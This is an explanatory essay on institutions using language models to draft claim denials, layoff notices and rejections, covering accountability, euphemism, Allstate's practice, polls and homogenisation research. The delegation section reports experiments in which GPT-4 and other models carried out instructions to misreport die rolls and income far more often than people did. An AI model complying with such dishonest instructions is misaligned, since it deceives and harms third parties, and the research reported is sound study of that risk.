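# AI-drafted bad news and institutional accountability: denials, layoffs and rejections written at scale

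## What is the worry about AI-drafted bad news?

AI-drafted bad news is a letter or email, written by a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, that tells someone of a decision against them. The decision might be an insurer's denial of a claim, an employer's layoff, or a rejection from a university or grant committee. People who receive these bad-news messages rarely see the decision being made, so they rely largely on the message when choosing whether to accept the outcome or contest it by asking for a review, appealing, complaining or suing.

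The worry is that when institutions use models to write denials, layoff notices and rejections at scale, their letters may settle into the same softened language, and there may be no identifiable person behind any one letter. Recipients may find it harder to see that an institution wronged them and to contest what it did. Few researchers have studied AI-drafted bad news directly, so much of the case rests on older work about euphemism, form letters and accountability.

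### Deciding, drafting and sending

Giving bad news involves making a decision, writing a message and sending it. A manager who turns down a request and emails the employee herself does all three. Large institutions divide these steps. An insurer can have software decide claims and staff write the letters, or have staff decide and a model write. AI drafting concerns only the writing, whether a person or software made the decision. A complaint that an algorithm scored a claim wrongly is about the decision, and it would still apply if a person had written the letter.

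The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divides the ordinary idea of a "speaker" into three roles. The animator produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the one whose position they establish and who is committed to them. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, illustrates the roles with a press secretary who reads out a statement, the speech writer who wrote it and the head of state who is responsible for it. In an AI-drafted denial, the model takes the speech writer's place, the employee who presses "send" takes the press secretary's, and the insurer, or one of its managers, is the principal. Speech writers do not answer to the public for a speech, so having a model write the letter does not by itself leave nobody responsible for it, but accountability becomes a problem if the principal is also hard to identify.

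At Allstate, a large American insurer, OpenAI's models already write nearly all claims emails and claims agents review them for accuracy, according to InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*. Fortune's *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (2025) puts the volume at 50,000 messages a day, but that figure covers customer messages in general, not denials specifically. An agent who checks for accuracy should catch a wrong sum, but she may miss that an email gives no reason for a denial if she doesn't think that is part of her check.

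### Accountability

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This sense can be tested, and it is narrower than the loose one, which means little more than decent conduct. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information, even if the forum never imposes any. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into the same steps of explanation, debate and consequences.

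Bovens wrote about European public bodies, so applying his definition to a private insurer or employer extends it, but its parts still fit fairly easily. The actor is the insurer or its claims manager, since Bovens says an actor can be an organisation or an individual. The forum is an appeals panel, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. The policyholder can ask questions, but she can seldom impose consequences on an insurer, so she has to take her case to a body that can.

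The letter therefore has a limited but necessary role. It gives the institution's first explanation, and it should also give the recipient the information needed to reach a forum. Candour alone would not make the insurer accountable, because a letter can explain a decision well and still offer no route to a review. Bovens similarly treats transparency as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, since openness does not guarantee that anyone in particular will scrutinise what is disclosed.

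Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision because many people handled it. AI drafting adds a contributor that no court or regulator can punish.

### Tact and sanitised language

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, draws on earlier linguistic research to list common ways people soften refusals, including apologies, hedges, explanations placed before the refusal, and offers of an alternative. All of these can be used without withholding information. Tactful wording spares the recipient's feelings and keeps every fact they need. Sanitised language also softens a message, but by hiding who acted, what they did, why, or what the recipient can do about it.

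*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, by the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), gives examples of sanitised language. Some government agencies, for instance, do not fire people but give them a "career alternative enhancement". Bandura also singles out the agentless passive, which makes an act look like the work of "nameless forces". "Your role was impacted" is a common example, since it leaves out who made the decision. Bandura writes about the conscience of the person who does the harm, and many of his examples come from war and political scandal. They do not show whether the same wording dulls the judgement of the person on the receiving end.

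Writers soften bad news for good and bad reasons, and the textbooks teach both together. A business-writing textbook from the University of Kansas divides the negative message into a buffer, an explanation, the bad news and a "redirect" towards a next step. It puts clarity first among its seven goals and calls an explanation an ethical requirement. It also tells writers to avoid legal liability, and never to admit or imply responsibility without written permission that lawyers have cleared. A model trained on material like this presumably learned both to explain bad news clearly and to avoid admitting responsibility for it.

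Sweeny and Shepperd (2007) argue in *Being the Best Bearer of Bad Tidings* that whoever gives bad news should guide the recipient towards a desired response, and that the right response depends partly on how controllable the situation is. This offers a standard for telling good softening from bad. Recipients have some control over a denial they can appeal, so a letter that soothes them into giving up fails by this standard. But an insurer and a policyholder may want different responses.

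An invented case shows the difference. An insurer refuses a claim for water damage, and its letter might read:

> Dear Ms Hale,
>
> I am sorry to send bad news while your kitchen is still out of use. I have refused your claim of 3 March for $6,200. Your policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones (section 4, clause 2), and our plumber's report concludes that this leak began several months ago. If you think the report is wrong, you can ask for a review until 30 June. Write to the appeals desk at the address below and include anything that shows when the leak began.
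>
> Paul Reyes, Claims Manager

Or it might read:

> Dear Policyholder,
>
> Following a review of the information provided, it has been determined that the recent submission falls outside the scope of available benefits. The file has accordingly been closed.
>
> Claims Department

A recipient needs to know who decided, what they decided, on what ground, and how to challenge it.

| What the recipient needs | First letter | Second letter |
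|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Paul Reyes, claims manager ("I have refused") | Missing ("it has been determined") |
| What was decided | Refusal of a $6,200 claim | Blurred ("falls outside the scope"), with no sum and no claim date |
| On what ground | The exclusion for slow leaks, and the plumber's report | Missing ("scope of available benefits" only restates the refusal) |
| How to challenge it | A review until 30 June, with an address and the evidence to send | Missing, and "closed" suggests there is no way |

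The first letter is warmer and includes all four items. The second is cold, omits three of them and is vague about the fourth. Warmth does not explain the difference, because Ms Hale could still appeal if the first letter had no opening apology, and adding "We understand how stressful this must be" to the second would not help her.

The four items also have to be true. If software refused the claim and Reyes only signed his name, the first letter misleads her about who decided. A statement of reasons gives the actual grounds for a decision, so if the insurer refused the claim for some reason other than the age of the leak, the letter doesn't contain one, however specific the paragraph looks. Some institutions are legally required to give those grounds.

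### Three claims that could each be false

The claim about language is that institutions drafting with the same few models will start to write alike, which researchers call homogenisation, and that their shared style will soften bad news. Either prediction could be wrong. House styles, lawyers and detailed instructions to the model may keep an insurer's letters distinct from a university's. Letters could also converge on plain wording, which most readers would welcome.

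Another worry is that no identifiable person chose the words, read them carefully and can explain them. This is false wherever a named official does those things. Even where it is true, it may matter less than it seems. Bovens points out that courts and other forums often avoid the problem of many hands by holding the organisation itself to account, without first finding the individual responsible.

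Only evidence about recipients can show whether an AI-drafted letter makes them less likely to notice a mistake or to appeal than the letter the institution would otherwise have sent. Recipients may see past the softer wording, and time and money may decide who appeals, whatever the letter contains. Even a fall in appeals would be ambiguous, because a letter that explains a correct decision well should also lead to fewer appeals.

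Proving one of these claims would not prove the others. Ten insurers could send nearly identical letters that each include a manager's direct telephone number and a clear appeal deadline. A hospital with a distinctive style could send unsigned letters that give patients no one to contact and no way to appeal.

### Form letters and the question of scale

Institutions were sending impersonal bad news in form letters long before language models existed. A form letter is written once and sent to many people, with names and dates filled in. Institutions have also long tried to make these letters look personal. Fischer (2012), in *When is an Office Like a Music Hall?*, describes automatic typewriters that produced form letters from punched paper rolls, like those in player pianos. According to the Library of Virginia, one Virginia commission paid $760 for such a machine in 1920 because it wanted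 each form letter to pass for an original.

Form letters also left out facts that recipients needed. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, was writing to more than 44 million people a year when GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed its letters in *Social Security Administration* (1994). The process was almost entirely automated. GAO staff examined a representative sample of 500 letters and found missing details and illogical order. Six years later, GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) found that letters still lacked one or more of four things: the reason for writing, the basis for the decision, its financial effect, and the recourse open to the person. Ms Hale needs nearly the same information, and these letters omitted it even though no language model was involved. The agency's own staff guidance, *Why Do We Need to Improve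 Our Notices?* (2015), says that someone who does not understand a notice can "fail to take needed action".

However, uniform wording was not the cause. According to the Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Social Security Notices and Letters* (2025), the agency's notices generally state the purpose of the letter, any decision and the reason for it. A standard letter sent to millions of people can include the essential information as easily as omit it. The fair comparison for an AI-drafted letter is therefore usually the form letter it replaces, not a thoughtful note from a manager who knows the case.

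The first worry is that AI drafting can spread the same wording across many institutions, while a form letter spreads it within one. If a manager likes the phrase "your role was impacted", the people she lays off read it, but her colleague may put things more bluntly. If the company writes the phrase into its template, everyone it lays off reads it. If a widely used model produces the phrase by default, people laid off by otherwise unrelated companies read it, though nobody at those companies chose it. The default works like a policy on wording, but because no one adopted it, no one has an obvious reason to review it.

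That argument rests on how defaults work, and nobody has yet measured the effect in real denial or layoff letters. The nearest evidence is from *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which compared more than 600 emails that people and models wrote while playing a human-resources officer at a fictional company. The models' emails clustered at the formal and empathetic end, while the human ones varied more. These findings are about tone, and a formal, empathetic email may keep the facts or leave them out. Models also don't always write softly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that they are blunt when they refuse users' requests on their own account. About 90 per cent of the refusals were explicit, and none of the models hedged. The default depends on the task, and an institution's instructions can presumably shift it.

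The second addition is that AI-drafted letters can be harder to inspect. A form letter is a single text that a lawyer can approve and a critic can quote. A model can word each letter differently and fit the explanation to the case, which a template does badly, but then nobody can approve the wording once for all the letters. An institution can still use a single instruction to require every draft to name the decision-maker and the appeal deadline, but someone has to read a sample of the letters to learn whether the model complied.

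## How much bad news do AI systems draft, and what changes when drafting is cheap?

Nobody has published a count of the denials, layoff notices and rejections that language models draft. Institutions send these messages privately, so researchers cannot collect them the way they collect press releases or web pages. The evidence comes from one well-documented insurer, a few polls by companies that sell workplace services, and studies of other kinds of writing. It shows that some institutions use AI to draft bad news, but it is not enough to estimate the total.

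### Allstate

Allstate's executives and its press office have given different accounts of how the company uses AI. In January 2025, Fortune reported that Allstate had tested a custom-built tool with 50 employees and then extended it to all 14,000 employees who investigate claims. The tool helped remove jargon from the 50,000 messages customers receive each day and make them more empathetic. By that account, staff might still write the messages and use the tool to edit them.

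Later that month the chief executive, Tom Wilson, told a Chicago audience that the company's 15,000 customer service agents now used AI to craft emails about claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025). In February the chief information officer, Zulfi Jeevanjee, told the Wall Street Journal that claims agents still looked at the emails "just to make sure they're accurate, but they're not writing them anymore". Tangermann summarised the interview for the technology site Futurism in *Allstate Says Almost All Its Communications About Insurance Claims* and added that Allstate expected no layoffs as a result.

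Allstate then tried to withdraw this account. Tangermann (2025) reports in *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec* that the company's media team asked Futurism to delete its article and later sent a table of changes, many of which would have removed or altered Jeevanjee's own words. A spokesperson said that employees are "responsible for drafting and sending all customer emails" and can choose to use AI tools to make them clearer. The spokesperson did not answer when Tangermann asked whether Jeevanjee had been lying or confused. The Wall Street Journal corrected only the number of insurance representatives and the name of a vendor that estimates repair costs.

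The two accounts can both be true of an agent who asks a model for an email, reads it and presses "send". That agent is responsible for drafting the email, in the spokesperson's sense, but is not writing it, in Jeevanjee's. The accounts do conflict over whether AI drafting is the normal practice or an option. Jeevanjee is probably more reliable on this, since he runs the technology and Wilson had said much the same two weeks earlier. But executives have reasons to exaggerate how far their companies have adopted AI, and no outsider has published an examination of the emails.

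None of these accounts includes the share of Allstate's 50,000 daily messages that are denials. If it were one in twenty, which is a guess, Allstate would send 2,500 denials a day.

### Polls of managers and employees

ZeroBounce, a company that sells tools for cleaning email lists, asked the most relevant question in *When AI Sends the Layoff Email*, its poll of 750 employees and 250 managers in the United States. Seventeen per cent of the managers, about 43 people, said they had used AI to draft or revise a layoff email, and 41 per cent said they had used it on a performance review. ZeroBounce does not say when it ran the poll or how it recruited people.

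The 17 per cent figure could overstate or understate how commonly managers use AI to draft layoff emails. "Draft or revise" includes a manager who wrote the email herself and had a model improve a sentence. But the figure is a percentage of all the managers, some of whom have presumably never laid anyone off. Among those who have written a layoff email, the proportion who used AI could be much higher.

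ZeroBounce also found that 16 per cent of laid-off employees suspected that AI wrote the layoff email, though they may have been wrong. Its finding about checking is more useful. Fourteen per cent of employees had copied a sensitive work message from an AI tool without editing it, though they may still have read it first.

News stories more often cite a larger figure from another vendor poll, which measures something else. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports on 1,342 American managers surveyed online in June 2025. About 65 per cent used AI at work, and 94 per cent of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of this last group, 66 per cent used it to decide on layoffs, which is about 40 per cent of all the managers polled.

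As the poll spread, reports stopped mentioning that its layoff figure covered only a smaller group of managers. The headline of Allwork.Space's *The Human Side Of Human Resources Appears To Be Fading* (2025) says that 66 per cent of managers use AI for layoff decisions. Srivastava's *60% of HR consult ChatGPT for layoff decisions* presents the share who use AI for any staff decision as the share who use it for layoffs. Employment lawyers at Law and the Workplace were more careful, and their *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025) introduces the results with "If a recent survey is to be believed".

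Even the correct layoff figure measures the use of AI for deciding, not drafting. Resume Builder's closest figure on drafting is for performance improvement plans, which tell employees that their work falls short and what must change. Among managers who use AI to manage people, 88 per cent use it to draft these plans. The plans are bad news for employees, so this figure may be better evidence about AI drafting than the layoff figure.

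A newer vendor poll has the same limitation. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey by ResumeTemplates.com of 1,000 managers, all of whom already used AI for decisions about their staff and worked at firms with more than 500 employees. It found that 59 per cent used AI to help decide layoffs, and that 43 per cent at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision without human review. Because of how the managers were selected, the poll cannot show how common these practices are among managers generally. The 59 per cent figure is lower than the 66 per cent in Resume Builder's poll, but this does not show a decline, since that poll included much smaller firms.

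Regulators have surveyed insurers more systematically, but mostly about decisions. The *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (NAIC, 2025), from the association of American state insurance regulators, reports that 84 per cent of the 93 health insurers that responded use AI or machine learning. Common uses include prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The survey's definition includes generalised linear models, a standard statistical technique that cannot generate text.

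### What public writing shows

Researchers have better data on documents that institutions publish. In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated what proportion of sentences in a whole collection of documents had been written or substantially changed by language models, leaving out simple corrections to spelling and grammar. When they tested their method on text from before ChatGPT's release, it wrongly flagged up to about 3 per cent.

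The estimated share of AI-assisted text in corporate press releases distributed through Newswire reached 24 per cent by December 2023 and stayed there until September 2024. In press releases from United Nations country teams, it rose from 3 per cent in early 2023 to nearly 14 per cent in late 2024. In job postings, it was 3 to 4 per cent overall but approached 10 per cent at small firms. Small firms founded after 2015 used language models more than three times as much as those founded before 1980.

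None of this text is bad news, and the pattern by company size may not hold for bad news. Liang and colleagues suggest that larger employers have the staff to tailor their job postings and often reuse them. A large insurer, however, must answer thousands of people about different claims. Allstate is an old and very large company, and its executives describe much heavier AI use than you would expect from the job postings.

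Growth in most of these collections had slowed by 2024, but later work suggests that the slowdown was temporary or specific to those texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 29.5 per cent of pages on .com domains contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. On American government domains, the figure was only 5.8 per cent, up 4 percentage points since December 2021. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) uses a cruder measure, the frequency of em dashes, which are common in AI-generated text. In press releases from members of Congress, that frequency was stable from 2021 to 2024 and then roughly doubled in 2025. The paper describes its interpretation as exploratory, and em dashes can't be used to determine who wrote any particular release.

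Public text shows that institutions have adopted these tools widely, but it cannot show whether they use them more or less freely for denials than for what they publish. A government office might be cautious about its website and still let staff draft emails with a model, or it might take more care over a letter that someone could challenge in court.

### What drafting and checking cost

If an insurer sends 50,000 messages a day, as Allstate does, and an employee needs 15 minutes to write each one, the writing takes 12,500 hours of work a day. An institution would want AI drafting to reduce that time. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the price of the software.

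| What staff do | Time per message | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 15 minutes | 12,500 |
| Check an AI draft | 1 minute | about 833 |
| Glance at an AI draft | 10 seconds | about 139 |

This estimate of the savings is probably too high. If 14,000 claims staff share the 50,000 daily messages, each handles between three and four a day, and AI drafting would save each person a little over four hours in a five-day week. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. Those workers had many different jobs, so the comparison is loose. But even half the calculated saving would be worth a great deal to a large insurer.

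Once a model writes the messages, checking takes up most of the remaining staff time. When employees wrote each message themselves, a minute of checking added less than 7 per cent to the work, so cutting it would have saved little. Now a manager who wants to save another hundred hours has to take them from the checks. She may find this cut easy to justify, since most drafts will look fine and an employee who approves hundreds in a row will seem to be adding nothing.

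Poor checking also affects policyholders and insurers unequally. If a letter omits the appeal deadline, the policyholder may lose money she was owed, while the insurer may never learn of the mistake. Complaints, lawsuits and regulators' penalties give the insurer some reason to keep checking, but only when someone notices the omission and acts on it.

Insurers' handling of claims may offer a precedent. Tangermann mentions an accusation that Cigna, an American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, staff could check all 50,000 messages in under 17 hours, or roughly one working day for two people. This is only an accusation, and it concerns claims rather than letters, but it suggests how little a formal requirement for human review might involve when volume is high.

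If AI drafting replaces a form letter, which takes almost no staff time once a lawyer has approved it, drafting with proper checks would take more staff time than the old system. The institution would then be even more tempted to skip the checks. It could avoid much of the extra work by having the model fill in only the explanation and keeping the appeal instructions fixed.

### Does handing over the words make a harmful decision easier to send?

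Someone who writes a refusal herself has to put into words what she is doing to another person. This can be unpleasant, and that may occasionally make her reconsider. If a model writes the refusal, she may send one she would have questioned had she needed to explain it herself. She may also send more refusals, because each takes less effort.

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement gives a reason to expect this. He holds that people usually avoid harming others because they would condemn themselves for it, and that they can switch this self-condemnation off. They can do so by using sanitised language, attributing the act to an authority, spreading responsibility across a group, or avoiding thinking about the consequences. AI drafting could make several of these easier at once. A manager does not have to invent the euphemism, she can tell herself that the system wrote the letter, and she can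 approve it without rereading the file. But dictating to a secretary gives some of the same relief, and the theory does not provide a way to estimate how much a model would add.

Managers were distancing themselves from the people they laid off long before AI could draft the message. Folger and Skarlicki (1998), in *When Tough Times Make Tough Bosses*, used a scenario study and a field survey to examine why managers often carry out layoffs curtly. They compared layoffs caused by mismanagement with layoffs caused by outside conditions. Mismanagement made managers more uncomfortable and led them to set aside less time for dismissal meetings. It was also associated with fear of the employee's reaction, such as a hostile confrontation. Managers may therefore be most eager to have AI write the message when their company is to blame for the layoffs.

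Lavelle, Folger and Manegold (2016) found a similar pattern in two experiments with experienced managers. Managers who had to pass on bad news distanced themselves more, and refused more often, when the decision-makers had used unfair procedures. Distancing hurts the recipient, but a refusal can protect her by forcing someone to look at the unfair decision again. If a model will write any letter on request, the institution loses the objections of employees who would have balked at writing it. The person who sends the letter can still object, but only after reading a finished and probably courteous draft.

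The best experiments on handing a questionable task to AI involve tasks other than writing letters. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program gave it a rule for each possible roll, chose example data to train it on, or set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

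When people reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The share was about 75 per cent among those who had to write explicit rules, about half among those who chose training data and about 15 per cent among those who used the dial. A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. People were more likely to cheat the less exactly they had to spell out the cheating. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, speaks of a "convenient moral distance" in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

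An instruction to a drafting tool could work like the dial. A claims manager who tells a model to "keep it short and reassuring, and avoid anything that invites a dispute" does not have to write "leave out the appeal deadline". If the letter then omits the deadline, she can believe she did not ask for that. This is an inference from the die-roll results, and it needs testing with real letters.

Other results from the same project weaken the comparison. People normally instruct a drafting model in ordinary language, which Köbis and colleagues tested separately by asking 390 participants to write instructions for both a human and a machine agent. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, a far smaller share than with the dial. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

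A second task did show a small difference. Participants earned money, reported their income and paid a 35 per cent tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. A manager willing to have a model write a misleading letter would therefore probably ask a human assistant for much the same thing.

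A human assistant would be more likely than an AI to refuse. In the die-roll task, people followed 42 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though the researchers paid them to comply, while GPT-4 followed 93 per cent. In the tax task, the figures were 26 per cent for people and 61 per cent for GPT-4. Together with the refusals that Lavelle and colleagues observed, these results provide the stronger argument that AI drafting removes a check, because it does not depend on managers becoming less scrupulous.

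That argument also has limits. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating. The most effective one told the model, at the end of the user's instructions, that it was not permitted to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. A general reminder about fairness reduced it much less. An insurer that wanted to could presumably forbid a model to omit appeal rights in the same way.

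Most denials also differ from cheating at dice, because the decision may be correct and the employee who sends it usually gains nothing personally. Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where group members contribute money to avert a shared loss. The same paper describes an older experiment in which people choosing a human agent to share out money tended to pick the one who would give away the least. The effect of delegation seems to depend on what people want from the agent, so an insurer that wants fewer disputes may get different letters than one that wants fewer misunderstandings.

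### A kinder and clearer writer

AI drafting may also improve the letters. Jeevanjee said that Allstate's earlier emails were full of jargon and "weren't very empathetic", partly because claims agents became frustrated. An agent writing her thirtieth email of the day to an angry customer may be curt or forget to explain a term, while a model does not get tired or resent the customer. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model rewriting people's emails made their tone more formal and empathetic, with the largest changes to the emails furthest from that tone.

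This would help most in the cases that Folger and Skarlicki describe. With a model, a manager too ashamed or frightened to spend long on a layoff could send a full explanation, including severance details and how to question the decision, instead of the two cold lines she might otherwise write. Easier drafting could also produce letters that nobody would otherwise write. An employer that never replied to unsuccessful applicants could answer each one.

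Allstate offers some support for this. Jeevanjee told Fortune that the tool had improved a measure of customer experience, and Wilson also claimed better outcomes. Both were describing their own company's project, and neither gave separate results for customers whose claims were paid and customers whose claims were refused. A customer may rate a pleasant email highly without noticing that it gives no reason. Still, plainer wording would help someone trying to understand a denial.

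The effect also depends on what the institution does with the time it saves. An insurer could have agents call people whose claims it denies, or read difficult files twice. Wilson said that he had not fired a hundred people because of the change, but that Allstate needed to hire fewer because agents no longer "spend time writing bad emails". Other companies that make the same choice may send kinder letters but have fewer employees available to explain them.

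## Does AI drafting make institutions sound alike?

Emails written by language models are more alike in tone than emails written by people are, and different models often give similar answers to the same request. Each model also has habits of its own, and on many measures models have become more distinct since 2024. This evidence comes from a workplace game, chatbot questions, essays and reviews. No published study appears to have measured whether real denial, layoff or rejection letters from different institutions have become more alike.

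### How letters could converge

If ten insurers each replaced their own templates with a language model, some would probably share a model, because only a few companies build the most capable ones. They might not know they shared it, since a vendor can build its drafting tool on another company's model. Insurers that chose different models would still get ones built by similar methods. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists shared architectures, similar early training and overlapping later training as reasons separately built models may respond alike.

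Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then train it on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This later training probably matters most for tone. If the judges favour warmth and polish, the model learns to supply both. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that people like models' sympathetic replies even though the replies tend to follow a template. Someone who rates a single reply can't see that thousands of other people would get a similar one.

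*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through these stages. The average distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after the training on examples to 0.172 after the training on preferences, on a scale where identical texts score 0. But the openings and closings of their answers became less alike during the later stages.

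The ten insurers would also ask for much the same thing, perhaps "a professional, empathetic letter explaining that we can't cover this claim". The phrasing of a request does affect the result. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that models wrote emails, job applications and resignation letters more formally when the prompt had linguistic features associated with men rather than women. Letters would therefore keep some variety if employees wrote their own prompts, but an insurer that builds one prompt into a shared tool would lose it.

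Finally, some employees will write a draft themselves and ask a model to improve it. If the model pulls every draft towards its own style, letters can become more alike even when people write the first drafts.

### An HR game

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in their human-resources game. Players write emails to deal with five situations at NeuroGrid, a fictional AI company:

- A new engineer wants a private office, and the player must refuse without dampening his enthusiasm for the job.
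- Two marketing employees have fallen out over a late advertisement, and the player must reconcile them.
- A remote worker with a newborn son must start coming to the office three days a week, and the player must get him to agree.
- A veteran engineer is unhappy for reasons he can't explain, and the player must discover the cause and propose a solution.
- A laid-off engineer, whose father is a major investor, can return if he recognises what went wrong, and the player must prompt him to do so.

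The more than 600 emails came from people, from models, and from models rewriting people's drafts. GPT-4o played the recipients and then judged whether each email achieved its goal. Gemini 3 Flash scored each paragraph from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality, and the researchers averaged the scores for each email.

The models' emails mostly scored high on both scales, while the human emails varied more. Few emails from either group were both formal and unsympathetic, like the "Dear Policyholder" letter in the invented water-damage case. An institution that replaced cold form letters with AI drafts would therefore probably send warmer letters, but so would others that made the same change.

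AI rewriting pushed human emails towards the same formal, empathetic tone. One player had told the remote worker that NeuroGrid was "a very rigid company" that ignores special circumstances. Claude 3.5 Haiku's version began by welcoming his newborn son, acknowledged how hard it is to balance work and family, and introduced the subject as "our upcoming workplace changes". The new opening is kinder but vaguer about what the company has decided.

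People passed 23.5 per cent of their attempts. The best models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, passed 54 and 48 per cent, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each passed 22 per cent. A model's rewrite of a human draft often did better than either a person or a model alone. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40 per cent of the time when writing from scratch and nearly 100 per cent when rewriting human drafts. Length explains part of the models' advantage. When the researchers held models to the length of human emails, Kimi K2 passed 30 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 passed 14 per cent, against 6 per cent for people.

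These rates give managers a reason to let models write, but they don't measure whether recipients were better informed. To pass the return-to-office scenario, the player has to get the employee to agree in writing, and under the judge's instructions, what the employee "actually thinks does not matter". The player must also leave out the company's poor performance, which is part of the real reason for the policy. An email can therefore pass by persuading the employee to accept the policy without giving him all the reasons for it.

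The researchers also had ten models rank the emails. In three of the five scenarios, stronger models preferred what the paper calls more "tactful" emails. Tact here means handling the situation without over-communicating or creating problems later, which is different from sparing feelings while keeping every necessary fact. In the private-office scenario, explaining company policy clearly counts as tactful, but mentioning the engineer's salary does not. In other scenarios, stating general goals counts as more tactful than giving specific detail. That may suit a quarrel between colleagues, but a denial letter needs specific detail.

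In a separate test with more models, pairs of more capable models agreed more often about which emails should pass. The most capable pairs scored about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only moderate, but it suggests another way institutions could come to sound alike. If they use models to check letters as well as write them, employees may learn to write whatever the models pass.

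The game probably exaggerates how varied people's workplace emails are. One player refused the private office with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem", which few HR officers would write. Some of the curt emails came from players annoyed at failing repeatedly. The tone scores depend heavily on a model's judgement, because two people checked them on only four emails. None of the scenarios is as serious as a dismissal or a denied medical claim. The laid-off engineer is getting good news, since the company may take him back.

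### Similar answers from different models

Studies of chatbots cover far more models, but the writing they test is less like office correspondence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that had no single right answer. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Some phrases matched exactly. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

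Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Answers to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas, so the score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts is a weak baseline. By this measure, two letters refusing a water-damage claim would look similar even if two people had written them independently.

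This criticism does not account for all of the similarity. In the original study, repeated answers from a single model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' different-idea pairs did. But the original study did not collect human answers to the same prompts, so it could not show that people's answers would have varied more.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models with a much smaller set of human answers, in 13 languages. In every language and on every measure, a model's answers were more alike than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* describes a similar result from Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creativity tests resembled each other far more than people's did. Both studies used tasks that left room for invention. A claims letter has to fit the facts of the claim, which leaves less room for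 variety whoever writes it.

Qiu and colleagues broke similarity down into 25 measures and compared 18 models. For each measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_within is the average difference between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, D_between is the average difference between answers from different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the average difference between answers picked at random across all prompts and models. If N is 1, switching models makes no difference. If N is 0, answers from two models to the same prompt differ as much as random pairs do. For closing phrases, the three differences were 0.100, 0.304 and 0.327, so N is 0.023 divided by 0.227, or about 0.10.

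| Feature of the answers | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, measured by embedding | 0.91 |
| Emotional tone | 0.80 |
| Exact wording | 0.34 |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 |
| Closing phrases | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues found that AI models expressed similar ideas, with similar emotion, in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The difference between models' closing phrases grew by 169 per cent, although models became more alike in how they used lists and paragraphs. The researchers tested mostly small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

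*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) also found that models keep their own styles. Reviews by six models fell into separate groups, even though the researchers had asked them to imitate particular people. A policyholder denied by two insurers that use different models might therefore notice similar warmth and explanations but different greetings and sign-offs. If both insurers used the same model with similar instructions, those might match too.

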